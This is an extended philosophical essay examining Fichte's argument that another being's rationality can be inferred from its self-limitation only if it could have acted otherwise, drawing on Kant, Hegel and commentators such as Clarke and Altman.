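# Why inferring another agent's rationality from its actions requires that it could have acted otherwise

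## Purposes, causes and the problem of other minds

Philosophers have proposed that we can soundly infer a being's rationality from what it does, or holds back from doing, only if it could have acted otherwise. Suppose a stranger crosses a field towards your garden and stops at its edge. She may have stopped out of courtesy, because she sees that the garden is yours. Or the gate may be locked, or a sudden paralysis may have seized her legs. The three cases look alike from the kitchen window, but her stopping shows reason only in the first. In the other two she could not have gone on, so she would have stopped whether or not she was rational, just as a cow would stop at a locked gate.

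All three strangers may be perfectly rational, and the paralysed one may be thinking clearly about how to call for help, but their halts have different explanations. The lock and the paralysis are causes. Given either of them, and the ordinary workings of gates and muscles, the stranger stays where she is whatever she thinks about it. This is causal necessity, in which prior causes and natural laws fix an event and reasons play no part.

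If the stranger stops out of courtesy, she stops for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that favours doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, even if the person never thought about it. The encyclopedia's example is Othello. He has no normative reason to kill Desdemona, who has been faithful to him. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believes she was unfaithful. In the garden example, the motivating reason is the one that matters. If the stranger stops because she mistakes a public park for your lawn, she is wrong about the facts, but her stopping still shows reason.

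The same entry reports an influential view that the reasons people act on are among the causes of what they do. On that view, courtesy causes the halt too, but it differs from the lock because it works through the stranger's grasp of a reason.

*Kant's Critique of Judgement* (Kant, 1914, a translation of the 1790 original) defines a purpose as the object of a concept, in so far as the concept is the cause of the object. Kant's example is a house that someone lets to tenants. The house causes the rent to come in, but the thought of the rent also caused the owner to build the house. Kant calls the first kind of connection one of efficient causes and the second one of final causes, and he describes the will as the capacity to act in conformity with the representation of a purpose. A rational being, as the term is used here, is one that acts on a concept of what it aims at and can be moved by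 reasons. It need not be clever or good, so even a hopeless chess player can be rational. A burglar who stops at the edge of your garden because the kitchen light is on has held back for a reason, just as the courteous stranger has. The burglar and the stranger both show self-limitation, which is an agent's not doing something open to it because of a reason it grasps.

### The problem of other minds

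You cannot observe which history led to the halt. This is an instance of the problem of other minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* puts as the question of how I know, or can justify believing, that other beings have thoughts and feelings. Avramides (2023), in *Notes to Other Minds*, quotes Descartes wondering whether he saw anything more than hats and coats that might conceal automatic machines. The encyclopedia calls doubt about every mind except my own the "thick" sceptical problem, which ends in solipsism, the possibility that I am alone in the universe. The "thin" problem is the everyday one that I am sometimes mistaken about what another person thinks or feels. The garden case is an example of the thin problem, because you take it for granted that strangers have minds and wonder only whether this halt came from one. With a being of an unfamiliar kind,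 the same question can become whether anything rational is there at all.

Even telepathy would not remove the difficulty. If I had your experience, it would be mine and no longer yours, which led the British philosopher A. J. Ayer to remark that telepathy is no better than the telephone. So philosophers have mostly tried to justify inferring other minds from behaviour, and two forms of this inference dominate.

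John Stuart Mill gave the argument from analogy in 1865. Other people have bodies like mine and show outward signs that I know feelings cause in my own case, so they have feelings too. Critics reply that this generalises from a single case and that nobody could ever check the conclusion. Another difficulty, as the garden example shows, is that even in my own case the same outward sign has had both kinds of cause. I have stopped at some gates out of courtesy and at others because I could not open them. Hyslop, a modern defender of the argument, warns against inferring like causes from like effects for much the same reason, since your behaviour may have a purely physical cause. He prefers to infer like effects in the mind from like causes in the body.

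The other form is inference to the best explanation. I believe in other minds as a physicist believes in electrons, because no rival hypothesis explains what I observe as well. Pargetter, who defends this view, considers the rival hypotheses that God works other people like puppets and that I alone have mental states that cause behaviour. Those are easy to dismiss, but a locked gate is a plausible rival, and you cannot call courtesy the best explanation of the behaviour until you have ruled out the locked gate.

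Ruling out the gate means establishing a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if things had been different. Here, the counterfactual is that if she had tried to walk on, she would have entered the garden. Despite its name, a counterfactual may have an "if" part that turns out to be true, as the entry on counterfactuals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone may argue that Jones swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing now. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a rough form of the American philosopher David Lewis's account, on which "if P had been the case, Q would have been the case" (in symbols, P □→ Q) is true exactly when Q holds in the closest possible world in which P holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the closest is the one most similar to the actual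 world.

In the closest world where the stranger at the locked gate tries to walk on into the garden, the gate is still locked and she does not get in. In the closest world where the paralysed stranger tries, her legs still fail her. The third stranger has an open gate and working legs, so she would enter the garden if she tried. Only she meets the counterfactual condition, which says that an agent's act counts as evidence of reason only if the agent could have acted otherwise.

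Elementary probability makes the point of the condition plain. An observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to it:

odds of "rational" after the halt = odds before × P(halt | rational) / P(halt | not rational)

Everything stops at a locked gate, so the probability of stopping is 1 whether or not a creature understands whose garden it is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing the creature stop doesn't change the odds that it understands. If the gate is open, creatures that understand might stop nine times in ten and others one time in ten (the figures are invented). Seeing a creature stop would then multiply the odds that it understands by nine.

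Being able to act otherwise is necessary for acting for a reason, but it is not sufficient. The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing good about doing so. This man does not seem to act for a reason. Someone might stop at hedges in the same way, and even if she could have gone on through an open gate, her stopping would not express any reason of hers.

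### The hexagon in the sand

In section 64 of the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant explains how someone can infer from a trace that it had an author. In his example, a man in a country that seems uninhabited finds a regular hexagon in the sand and concludes that somebody drew it.

The man first recognises that the figure falls under a concept, because its six equal sides and six equal angles follow from a single rule. He then considers the possible causes around him: the sand, the nearby sea, the winds, and animals whose footprints he knows. It seems to him so unlikely that any of these would produce such a figure that it is as if no natural law could. That leaves a cause that had the concept of a hexagon and followed it, and only reason can supply such a concept. He therefore regards the figure as a purpose, and more exactly as a product of art. Kant adds the Latin phrase *vestigium hominis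 video*, "I see the trace of a man."

The inference depends mostly on the search through natural causes. Kant requires that the form be contingent with respect to the laws of nature. Every grain in the hexagon still lies where pushes and gravity have left it, just like every grain on the rest of the beach. But under ordinary wind and water, the laws of nature allow countless arrangements of the sand and have no tendency towards this one. The hexagon matches a concept, and that concept can explain the arrangement only because the sand could have lain otherwise.

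A snowflake also has six sides. In section 58, Kant describes how needles of ice join at angles of 60 degrees as water freezes, with more needles attaching at each vertex. Six such angles make a full turn, so this process should be expected to produce a six-sided figure. Kant says that snow figures often seem very artistic and are extremely beautiful, but he attributes them to mechanism alone, with no idea of the figure behind them. A figure in the snow may therefore have the same outline as one in the sand, though only the one in the sand is evidence of an author. A traveller who knew nothing of crystals might well look for whoever had carved the snow, so the inference to an author is only as good as the observer's list of natural causes.

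Kant calls the appearance of being arranged for an end "purposiveness", and he allows that a thing may have it without anyone having intended that end. We may be able to understand the thing only by imagining a will behind it, but that is a fact about our understanding. Living things are his main example. In a watch, each wheel is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another wheel, and the maker is separate from the watch. A tree builds itself from material it has processed, repairs some of its own injuries and produces more trees. Kant declines to infer a craftsman from it. Fichte later objected that purposiveness by itself never proves a rational cause.

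The stranger who stopped at the garden could have walked on, just as the sand could have lain differently instead of forming a hexagon. In each case, a reason or a concept is supposed to explain what happened. The stranger's case is harder because standing still is about the simplest thing a body can do and has many possible causes, whereas wind and water are unlikely to form a regular hexagon.

### What Fichte wanted from Kant

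Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814) began studying Kant because he needed money. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762—1814)*, he agreed in 1790 to tutor a student in Kant's philosophy while knowing very little about it, and reading Kant led him to abandon determinism, which he had found at odds with human freedom. He taught at Jena from 1794 to 1799 and said his own philosophy kept to the spirit of Kant's, if not the letter. In the *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796–97), published while he was there, he argues that I know another being is rational because it limited itself when it could have gone further.

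Fichte complained that Kant had never explained how I come to assume that there are rational beings outside me. Clarke (2004), in *Fichte's theory of Intersubjectivity*, quotes lectures in which Fichte calls this omission the most striking proof that Kant's philosophy is incomplete, though he grants that the *Critique of Judgement* "came very close" to an answer. The omission matters for ethics because Kant's moral law commands us to treat rational beings always as ends and never merely as means, and nobody can obey it without knowing which beings are rational. In an August 1795 letter to the philosopher Karl Leonhard Reinhold, Fichte asked which appearances in the material world he should apply the concept of rationality to. He asked why he rides a horse without its permission but has more qualms about the man who lends it to him. Kant would have to reply that Fichte already knows the answer.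 Fichte accepted that reply as correct but denied that it was philosophical, because it doesn't justify drawing the line between rational and other beings where everyone draws it.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant had suggested that I can represent another thinking being only by transferring my own consciousness to it. Clarke objects that this assumes what it should establish, that I must think of certain bodies as thinking beings in the first place. It also doesn't help with the horse, since I could transfer my consciousness to the horse, or even to the gate. Fichte needed something in the other's conduct that would entitle me to make the transfer in one case and not in another.

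### Being rational and showing it

Two claims about the ability to act otherwise are easily confused. The first, about rationality itself, is that a being that cannot act otherwise is not rational. The second, about evidence, is that I may infer from an action that its agent is rational only if the agent could have acted otherwise. Fichte's inference from self-limitation depends directly on the second claim.

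Neither claim implies the other. If someone has glued a compass needle in place pointing north, you can't tell from its direction whether it is magnetised. The direction is evidence of magnetism only if the needle is free to swing, but the needle can be magnetised even when it is stuck. Similarly, the second claim could hold while the first is false. Conversely, suppose that every rational being does have a general ability to act otherwise. The paralysed stranger may have this ability, and use it in deciding whom to call for, but we still can't infer that she is rational from her standing at the hedge, because on this occasion she could not have walked on.

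Kant's idea of a holy will challenges the first claim. As Clarke describes it, such a will has principles that coincide perfectly with what reason requires, so the word "ought" does not apply to it. If it cannot act against reason, then either it is a rational being that lacks the ability to act otherwise, or "could" must be read in a sense that gives it that ability. Either way, the second claim still holds, at least at the locked gate, where a holy will would stop like everyone else and an onlooker would learn nothing from its stopping. To refute that claim, a critic would need an action that reveals its agent's reason even though no other action was open to the agent.

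## Why purposeful-looking behaviour does not prove a rational cause

In 1794, two years before the *Foundations of Natural Right*, Fichte gave a first answer to how one being can recognise another as rational, in the second of his *Lectures Concerning the Scholar's Vocation*. He needed an answer because he defined society as the relation between rational beings, and nobody can work out a person's place in society without some idea of who belongs to it. Clarke points out that Fichte is asking both how I come to assume that there are rational beings besides me and by what features I pick them out.

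Fichte thought it superficial to answer that experience teaches us both, because experience shows only that I have representations of other rational beings. Even the "egoist", who doubts that anything outside his own mind corresponds to these representations, admits to having them. Fichte was also dissatisfied with Kant's position, which he understood to be that we ourselves bring other rational beings into experience to explain certain parts of it. People do explain things that way, but Fichte wanted to know what entitles them to do so.

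He himself explained the assumption by a human drive to make the world agree with our concepts. Because people have the concepts of reason and rational action, he thought, they require something in the world to match them. This drive may well explain why people look for other rational beings, but it is not evidence that they will find any.

### A mark that can only rule things out

Fichte begins his search for the features that identify a rational being with purposive activity, from which Kant's traveller inferred that a human had drawn the hexagon in the sand. He accepts purposiveness only as a negative criterion. A thing that lacks it had no rational author, but a thing that has it may or may not have had one. Even the negative criterion can mislead an observer, since a smuggler may deliberately make his path look as if goats had made it.

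Purposeful-looking behaviour does not prove a rational cause, because living things can show it without reasoning. Fichte describes purposiveness as the harmony of many parts in a unity, and organic nature produces such harmony all the time. He attributes it to organic rather than mechanical laws, but what follows from organic laws still follows necessarily. A seedling, for example, bends towards a window as if it wanted the light. Given the light and the way stems grow, it would have bent whether or not it had a concept of light, so its bending is not evidence either way. The seedling therefore fails the counterfactual condition in the same way as the stranger at the locked gate.

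Fichte says that nature works by necessity and reason works freely, so a harmony achieved freely would be a sure sign of reason. We would still have to tell from experience which effects came about freely and which necessarily.

### A test by interaction

Fichte held that I cannot observe freedom even in myself. He took freedom to be the ultimate ground that explains all consciousness, so it cannot be one of the things I am conscious of. When I decide to raise my arm, I can notice only that I am aware of no cause except my own will. Fichte was prepared to call this lack of awareness an awareness of freedom, as long as one first makes clear what one means by it. But it is weak evidence of freedom, since a man who snaps at his children because he has skipped lunch may also be unaware of any cause.

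Fichte extends the idea to other beings with a test. Suppose I know the law by which something has behaved so far, and I freely act on that thing. If its behaviour changes in a way that natural laws still explain, I have learned nothing about whether it is rational. But if only the law on which I based my own action can explain the change, Fichte concludes that the thing is rational and free, as I am. Using Kant's terminology, he calls the result an interaction governed by concepts, and this is what he means by society.

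Suppose a prisoner taps on the wall of his cell twice, then three times, then five. If he hears two, three and five taps back, they may be an echo, since stone reflects sound whether or not he is there. If he hears seven taps back, an echo does not explain them. Seven is the next prime number, so it looks as though someone next door has grasped that he was listing the primes. That person must also have taken his taps to come from a being that follows rules. Clarke likewise concludes from Fichte's test that if I may infer that the other is rational, I may also infer that the other recognises me as rational.

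This is an argument from analogy, but Clarke distinguishes it from Mill's. Mill starts from an observed connection between his own feelings and behaviour, whereas Fichte starts from the best explanation of his own action, which he takes to be freedom. Fichte's argument also requires me to act on the other being and see how it responds. Kant's traveller can't do this, because he has only a finished figure and a list of natural causes to go over, but the prisoner can tap out the square numbers next and see whether his neighbour follows the change.

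The reply also shows more about its author than the hexagon does. Clarke remarks that the hexagon is evidence of a being that can do geometry, while a free response is evidence of a practical being, one that can deliberate and act. In his example, someone who regards her postman as a mail-delivery machine has noticed the postman's skill but overlooked everything else that makes him a rational being.

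The weak point is the requirement that nothing else could explain the change. The prisoner has ruled out an echo, but he hasn't ruled out causes he has never heard of, just as a traveller who knows nothing about crystals hasn't ruled out the real cause of a snowflake. Clarke objects that Fichte treats an inference to the best explanation as if it gave certain knowledge. The test can rule out the particular cause the observer had in mind, but it cannot show that no cause determined what the other being did.

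### The observer's own contribution

In 1794, Fichte asked whether nature might have produced the order we find in a thing. In 1796, he raised the more radical question of whether we might have produced it ourselves, in *Foundations of Natural Right According to the Principles of the Wissenschaftslehre* (the last word is his name for his philosophical system).

He accepts that an effect has a rational cause when a concept of it must have come first, but says this doesn't help, because we still have to judge which effects those are. An observer can make sense of any effect after the fact, and a more intelligent observer will find a concept that fits its parts more neatly. A strong chess player may see a subtle plan in a position that a toddler reached by pushing the pieces about, but the player supplies that plan, and nothing about the board guarantees that the toddler ever had it. Kant's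 traveller likewise brings the concept of a hexagon to the figure in the sand, and he needs some further reason to believe that another mind had the concept before him.

Fichte thinks there must be such a reason somewhere. He argues that we could not wrongly infer a rational cause unless someone had at some point inferred one correctly, because otherwise the inference would never have occurred to us. This doesn't follow, because I might learn what it is for a concept to precede an effect from my own case, by drawing hexagons, and then be wrong every time I applied the idea to somebody else.

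Fichte argues that a rational cause acts on a concept of an end, and that it cannot form this concept without some knowledge of the object it will act on. So a better criterion would be an effect that is impossible unless its cause has such knowledge. He thinks only the production of knowledge qualifies, because we can conceive of a natural force producing almost anything, but we can conceive of knowledge only as coming from knowledge. If the only possible end of an effect is to produce knowledge in someone, then its cause must be rational.

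For Fichte, we can infer a rational cause only if it is impossible to think of any other end for the action, and the action is unintelligible unless we take it as an attempt to get someone to know something. He anticipates the objection that natural forces also seem to produce knowledge constantly, as when I learn from thunder that a storm is nearby. He answers that when people say nature teaches us a lesson, they mean that a person who chooses to observe the event can learn from it, among other things, not that the event had no purpose except to teach.

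This makes the criterion depend mostly on intention rather than knowledge. Thunder and a shouted warning may both leave me knowing that I should go indoors, but only the shout was intended to do so. An observer who applies the criterion must therefore already be able to distinguish sounds intended to inform him from sounds that merely do inform him.

### The summons

Fichte's example of an effect that meets the criterion is the summons (*Aufforderung*), which calls on someone to act freely and leaves the response to them. He reaches it through a puzzle about self-consciousness. Fichte argues that to be conscious of myself, I must ascribe to myself the power to act in the world. I can do this only in relation to an object I could act on, so I must have grasped that object beforehand. But I can grasp it as an object only by contrast with my own activity, so I must already have been conscious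 of my activity. Each moment of self-consciousness seems to require an earlier one, which would leave no first moment.

McNulty (2016), in *Transcendental Philosophy and Intersubjectivity*, argues that this difficulty is genuine and not, as some readers suspect, Fichte's invention, because agency and cognition each depend on a prior exercise of the other, so neither could ever get started. Fichte's solution is an object that doesn't have to come before my activity, because it presents my activity to me. For example, someone at a card table says "your turn" to a player whose mind has wandered. The words constrain her in that they come from outside and she does not choose to hear them. But they present her to herself as someone who could now play a card or decline to. If she understands them, she acts freely either way, since refusing to play is also a choice.

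Morgan and Ware (2020), in *The Second Person in Fichte and Levinas*, note that the summons conveniently fits Fichte's need for an object that is both external to the subject and identical with the subject's own activity. A critic might protest that Fichte created this object rather than discovered it. This charge, that he knew what kind of object would complete his argument and then found it, resembles the one he brings against the traveller.

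Fichte infers a summoner from the summons. The player feels the words as a limit on her, so she supposes that something is limiting her. This cause has to account for the particular influence she feels, which she can understand only as a call to act. The call is meant to get her to act of her own accord. A push can move a billiard ball that understands nothing, but "your turn" can get a player to play freely only if she first understands it. Whoever issued the call must therefore have supposed that she might be able to understand it and decide for herself, or the call would have had no point. To suppose this, the summoner must have the concepts of reason and freedom. Only an intelligence has concepts, and since Fichte believes he has already shown that intelligence is impossible without freedom, the summoner must be a free and rational being.

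The summoner need not be sure that the other is rational. Someone who calls "is anybody there?" into a dark house doesn't know whether anyone will hear, but the question makes sense only if someone might. At the start, Fichte requires only that the summoner judge it possible that the other is rational, which Kant would call a "problematic" judgement.

A traveller who finds a hexagon can understand it completely as a figure without deciding whether it was meant for him or for anyone. It could have been an ornament, the plan of a hut or the court for a game. A sound, however, is a question only if someone is asking it. If a stranger at the edge of the garden asks, "Is this yours?", you understand her as asking something only when you take her to want an answer and to think you can give one. She has also left you free to say yes, lie or ignore her.

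### Clarke's objections

Clarke turns Fichte's criticism of Kant back on Fichte. If the traveller may have read his own concept of a hexagon into the sand, the person who hears a summons may have read an intention to inform into what she heard. Suppose a visitor knocks at a cottage and a parrot inside calls "who's there?" The visitor can't take this as a question without supposing that someone is asking it, just as Fichte maintains. Fichte has explained what the visitor commits himself to by hearing a question, but not how he can tell whether he has heard one.

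Fichte infers a rational author because no end other than producing knowledge would make the action intelligible. Clarke's other objection is that failing to find another explanation does not rule one out. The effect might still be the chance product of natural processes.

Clarke thinks both objections are sound, but he softens them by reading two conditions into Fichte's claim to certainty. The first is that the subject must be undergoing the influence when making the inference. Clarke finds a hint of this in Fichte's remark that an observer can make sense of any effect "once it exists", which he takes as an attack on reasoning from a finished product back to an absent cause. The phrase is weak evidence for that reading. The condition distinguishes the summons from the hexagon on the beach, whose author has left, but not from the parrot, which is present and talking. It would also rule out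 a letter, although a letter that asks how I am is far better evidence of a rational author than many noises I hear at first hand.

The second condition is that the other being must confirm the judgement by continuing to act in a way that shows respect. Until then the judgement is problematic. Only the later conduct makes it "categorical", which for Fichte means that I must now accept it. This is much closer to how people settle such doubts. The visitor answers, "It's Anna, can I come in?", and the voice calls "who's there?" again. After a third round, she will probably suspect that the voice belongs to a caged bird.

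Later in the thesis, Clarke doubts that confirmation can do what Fichte wants from it. If the first inference is uncertain, he says, it is hard to see how repeating it could make it certain. He is right that repetition cannot produce certainty, because the odds always remain finite, but it may still help a great deal. Suppose that each of two independent responses is nine times as likely from a rational being as from anything else (the figures are again invented). Together they turn even odds into odds of 81 to 1.

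Independent confirmation is difficult to get. If the visitor's rival hypothesis is that a parrot is speaking, a second "who's there?" is about what she should expect, so the repetition adds no support for a person and may count against one. Confirmation is strongest when the other being responds to something new that I have done, as in the 1794 test, and when the rival hypothesis would not lead me to expect that response.

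### Does the argument prove that others exist?

Fichte's reasoning about the summons is a transcendental argument, which starts from something we all grant, such as that we are self-conscious, and asks what must be so for it to be possible. Clarke uses a distinction between truth-directed arguments, which conclude that the world is a certain way, and belief-directed arguments, which conclude only that we must believe it is. The philosopher Barry Stroud raised a well-known objection to the truth-directed kind. Whatever condition the argument names, a sceptic can reply that our starting point is possible as long as we believe the condition holds.

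Clarke reads Fichte's earlier argument for an external world as belief-directed, because Fichte claims only to have deduced our *belief* in such a world. He thinks the argument for other rational beings has to be truth-directed, meaning that it must show they exist. The egoist of the 1794 lecture already admits to representing other people, so an argument that he must keep doing so would not trouble him. Altman (2018), in *Fichte's Practical Response to the Problem of Other Minds*, also takes Fichte to be justifying the claim that others exist, since I could not be a subject unless someone else had summoned me. Some of Fichte's text supports Clarke and Altman, such as his claim that people become human only among other humans, so there could never have been just one.

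Elsewhere Fichte's wording is weaker. He sets out to prove the theorem that a rational being cannot ascribe free activity to itself without ascribing it to others and *presupposing* that they exist. Wood, in *Fichte's Philosophy of Right and Ethics*, similarly summarises the conclusion as the claim that the I is possible only if it conceives of another I. *Check and Summons (Anstoß and Aufforderung)* goes much further and denies that Fichte meant to justify belief in other minds at all. On this reading, the summons is a demand that reason makes on the individual, who pictures it as an appeal from outside. Fichte would then be trying to show that experience of other people requires nothing beyond the states and activities of the I, which if anything undermines our confidence that other people exist.

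Whatever Fichte intended, his argument as it stands supports only the belief that someone has summoned me. It requires that I understand some influence as a summons, and a convincing enough imitation would let me do that. To show that there is a real summoner, Fichte needs the further premise that nobody could come to understand anything as a summons unless someone had actually summoned them. He does hold something similar, because he says that the summons to free activity is what we call upbringing and that every human being needs an upbringing. He even says that a spirit brought up the first human couple. The claim is plausible for ordinary children, but the reasons for believing it come from observing how children grow up, and Fichte wanted to derive it from the concept of a human being, without relying on experience.

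Clarke also questions the starting point of Fichte's argument, that self-consciousness requires me to think of myself as able to set ends and pursue them. Perhaps I need only be aware of myself as something that perceives and thinks. If so, a purely contemplative being could be self-conscious without a summons, and Fichte's argument would not apply to it.

Even a successful proof would leave open which beings are rational. Altman considers the view that the summons gives me grounds for thinking that some other rational being exists, but no criterion for telling which beings are rational. He objects that a summons can work only if it comes from a particular being whom I recognise as rational, and he points out that Fichte later lists signs of rationality, such as an expressive face and actions not governed by instinct alone. But Fichte had refused to accept such appearances as proof in 1794.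 Proving that somebody must once have summoned Fichte would not settle the question in his letter to Reinhold, because it would not show whether the summoner was the man who lent him the horse or the horse itself.

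## Fichte's argument from self-limitation

In section 4 of the *Foundations of Natural Right*, Fichte argues that I know another being is rational because it has limited itself so that I have room to act. He has already claimed that I become conscious of myself only when someone summons me to act freely. He now asks how I distinguish myself from whoever summoned me. To do this, I have to work out what each of us contributed to my action.

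Fichte answers that the summoner and I are jointly responsible for my having acted at all. The summoner determined which actions I could choose from, and I alone chose among them. Fichte calls this range of possible actions a sphere. Here, an agent's sphere of action means the set of actions open to it, which another agent can respect or invade.

Suppose a woman has covered a small library table with her papers when a student comes looking for a seat. She moves the papers to one half and nods at the empty chair. The student can now sit and read, sit and write, or walk away. If he sits and writes, he can regard that choice as his own and the cleared space as her doing.

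### The steps of the argument

Fichte gives the inference in a few dense sentences, which come to six steps:

1. I take the being that summoned me to be free.
2. As a free being, it "could also have overstepped the sphere that presently determines it", and could have done so in a way that left me unable to act freely.
3. It did not overstep its sphere.
4. It therefore limited itself.
5. It did so through a concept of my freedom, because in calling on me to act freely it supposed that I might be able to.
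6. Only a rational being can limit itself through such a concept, so it is rational.

Step 2 is the counterfactual condition. Suppose a high partition runs down the middle of the table, so that the woman could not have put anything on the student's side. His half is still clear, so step 3 is true, but step 4 no longer follows from it. The partition explains the clear half, and it would also have stopped papers blown by a draught. The woman has not limited herself, so there is no self-limitation for step 5 to explain.

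Even with the partition in place, however, her nod is evidence of reason, because it invites the student to sit down and she could have kept her eyes on her work. Fichte treats the summons and the restraint as one act, because anyone who wants me to act freely must leave me room to do so. But a summons can occur without restraint. A prisoner who taps a question on the wall cannot invade the next cell, yet his taps are good evidence of reason, and he could have tapped something else or nothing. The argument therefore requires the other being to have had some alternative to the conduct from which I infer its reason, but that alternative need not be invading my sphere.

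Fichte also distinguishes the power to choose, which he calls formal freedom, from the actions that someone leaves open to herself. By keeping to half the table, the woman gives up some of the actions open to her but keeps her formal freedom, since she could spread her papers out again at any moment. Limiting oneself can therefore be an exercise of freedom rather than a loss of it.

### Force and its moderation

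Fichte says that any display of force, however strong, could come from a natural power working by mechanical laws. A gust of wind could clear the table more thoroughly than the woman did, and a flood could clear the whole library. He concludes that only the "moderation of force by means of concepts" is an unmistakable sign of reason and freedom.

Moderation alone would not be enough, since the governor on a steam engine closes a valve as the engine speeds up, and a cat may keep its claws in while it plays. The words "by means of concepts" are supposed to exclude such cases, but the student can't see a concept, only papers moving across a table. He can, however, observe how well the movement suits his own possible actions. The woman clears the side where the empty chair is, makes about as much room as someone needs for writing, and does it when he arrives. Unlike the governor, which responds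 to the engine's speed, she seems to be responding to what he might want to do. This is good evidence that she has a concept of him as someone who can act, but it is not the unmistakable sign that Fichte promised.

Her motive need not be admirable. Clarke (2009), in *Fichte and Hegel on Recognition*, argues that recognition in the *Foundations* is not a moral attitude, because Fichte wants a system of law that would work even among people who care only about themselves. If the woman makes room because she hopes the student will watch her bag later, she has still limited herself for a reason, and she still has to think of him as someone who can decide whether to watch it.

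Coercion weakens the evidence. As Clarke explains, Fichte thinks a threat can produce recognition by making people's own interests depend on recognizing others. Suppose a librarian fines anyone who takes up more than half a table. The woman can still overstep and pay the fine, so her restraint meets the counterfactual condition, and it suggests that she understands fines. But it is much weaker evidence that she has considered the student's freedom, because to avoid a fine she might leave the same space for an umbrella on a reserved chair.

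Hegel thought that people prove their freedom by risking their lives rather than by limiting themselves. He did not spell out the argument, but Clarke (2014) reconstructs it in *Fichte, Hegel, and the Life and Death Struggle*. Hegel accused Fichte of conceiving of freedom as the absence of any limit. On that conception, holding back cannot prove that someone is free, because it is itself a limit. Someone would have to show that they are willing to give up everything that ties them to nature, including life. This is why, in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, two individuals who seek recognition fight to the death. By attacking, each one risks his own life and also finds out whether the other will risk his. If he played Russian roulette, he would risk his own life without learning this about the other. But the dead cannot recognise anyone, so Hegel has the survivors learn that life matters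 to them as well.

Risking one's life is no better evidence of reason than restraint is. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, and a guard dog may attack a man with a gun. To count either act as evidence of reason, an observer would have to show that the animal could have acted otherwise and that it acted for a reason it grasped, and he would have to show the same about restraint. Fichte also has a reply to the charge about freedom. In the *Foundations*, he says that being free means being able to carry out the concepts of one's actions, and a person who has decided to work on half a table can do that.

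### Why leaving someone alone is not enough

A stone on the library table would also leave the student his half, but it fails at step 2 because it could not have done anything else. The stone is not Fichte's example, but he sets a condition that excludes it. He says that if I want another person to recognise me as rational, I must not only refrain from treating him as a thing but also act towards him as a rational being and interact with him, because otherwise we remain "absolutely nothing for each other."

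Some rational people also fail this condition. Suppose a reader at the far end of a long table is so absorbed in her book that she has not noticed the student. She could have spread her things out in front of him, so she passes step 2, but she fails step 5 because she doesn't know he is there and so isn't leaving the space for him. Her keeping to her end of the table is therefore not evidence that she is rational.

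Fichte observes that even when I am in plain view of someone, only he knows whether he has given me any thought. To find out, I have to do something that gets a response. Likewise, if I privately think of someone as a rational being, that makes no difference to him until I act on it, because he has no access to my thoughts.

An omission can be enough. A driver who has the right of way may wait while a cyclist crosses in front of her. If each of them can see that the other has noticed, then by waiting she treats the cyclist as someone with somewhere to go. The absorbed reader, by contrast, gives no sign that her conduct depends on the student. Even pushing her bag out of his way would not be such a sign, since she might do it while reaching for a pen.

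### How recognition becomes mutual

The woman still has very little evidence about the student. When she nodded at the chair, she only supposed that he might understand, which is the provisional, or "problematic", judgement that a summons requires. If he sits down and keeps his books on his own half, he limits himself because of her, and she can reason about him as he reasoned about her. Her provisional judgement then becomes a firm, or "categorical", one.

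Commentators disagree about how firm a categorical judgement is. In his 2004 thesis, Clarke took it to be one that is necessarily true, but by his 2014 paper he took it to mean that the other being actually is rational and that I judge this on conclusive evidence. The later reading is more plausible, because nothing about where the student puts his books could make it a necessary truth that he is rational. Even so, "conclusive" is too strong for what she has seen. Clarke mentions that in a 1792 essay Fichte seemed to allow categorical judgements on probable grounds, and that weaker standard fits the library example much better.

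Fichte describes two ways the student could fail to confirm her judgement. First, he might not realise another free being is in front of him. Fichte says that he would then not be rational, because something required by the laws of reason would not have happened. This does not follow, since he may just have been looking the other way when she nodded. Second, he might understand her and still spread his books over the whole table. Then, according to Fichte, she could not infer that he is rational, because only his self-limitation would make that inference necessary.

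Fichte derives mutual recognition from this dependence. I know the other as rational because of how he treats me, but how he treats me depends on what he knows of me and on how I treat him, and so on without end. Fichte concludes that neither of us can recognise the other unless we both do. Whether he is right depends on the kind of recognition he means. Clarke distinguishes cognitive recognition, which is identifying a being as rational, from practical recognition, which is treating it accordingly. Cognitive recognition can be one-sided. For example, a detective behind a one-way mirror knows that the suspects are rational, although they don't know he is there. Fichte's conclusion is more plausible for practical recognition, because he is looking for a recognition that is valid for both parties and that each can hold the other to, whereas the suspects cannot hold the detective to anything.

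If each person had to wait for the other to go first, no one would ever recognise anyone. Fichte avoids this by letting the exchange begin with a guess. Clarke explains that, later in the book, Fichte says the human body prompts this guess. A horse can walk only on all fours, but people can train their bodies to move in countless ways, and Fichte thinks we can make sense of such a body only as the body of a free being. The student's body may therefore be what prompted the woman to nod at him, but it doesn't show that he is rational, because a good waxwork would look the same to her from across the room.

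Fichte thinks that once each person has acted on the judgement that the other is a free being, logic, not morality, requires both to keep acting on it. My freedom consists in being able to carry out plans, and plans concern the future. So when I claim a sphere for myself, I am also demanding that the other person stay out of it from now on, and that he do so by his own choice, since he is free too. Fichte derives his principle of right from this. It requires me to limit my freedom because I conceive of the other person as someone who may also be free.

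### Is the argument circular?

The argument starts by taking the other being to be free and ends by concluding that it is rational. For Fichte, nothing can have reason without freedom, so anyone who doubts that the woman is rational will also refuse to grant step 1. The other's freedom seems to be a premise of the very argument that is meant to reveal it. (This is a different circle from the one about how self-consciousness could ever begin, which Fichte raised himself and used the summons to escape.)

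One defence is that I posit the other's freedom and her reason together, rather than establishing her freedom first. The text supports this defence. Fichte says that I form the concepts of myself as free and of the other as free in a single moment of reflection, that the two concepts depend on each other, and that this act already contains everything else in the argument. The six steps would then set out what the student is committed to when he takes the nod as an invitation, just as someone who takes a slip of paper to be a banknote is committed to thinking that a bank issued it and that shops will accept it. None of these beliefs is supposed to prove the others, so there is no vicious circle. But they would fit together just as well if the note were a forgery. The defence therefore saves the argument as an account of what the student believes, but not as evidence that his belief is true.

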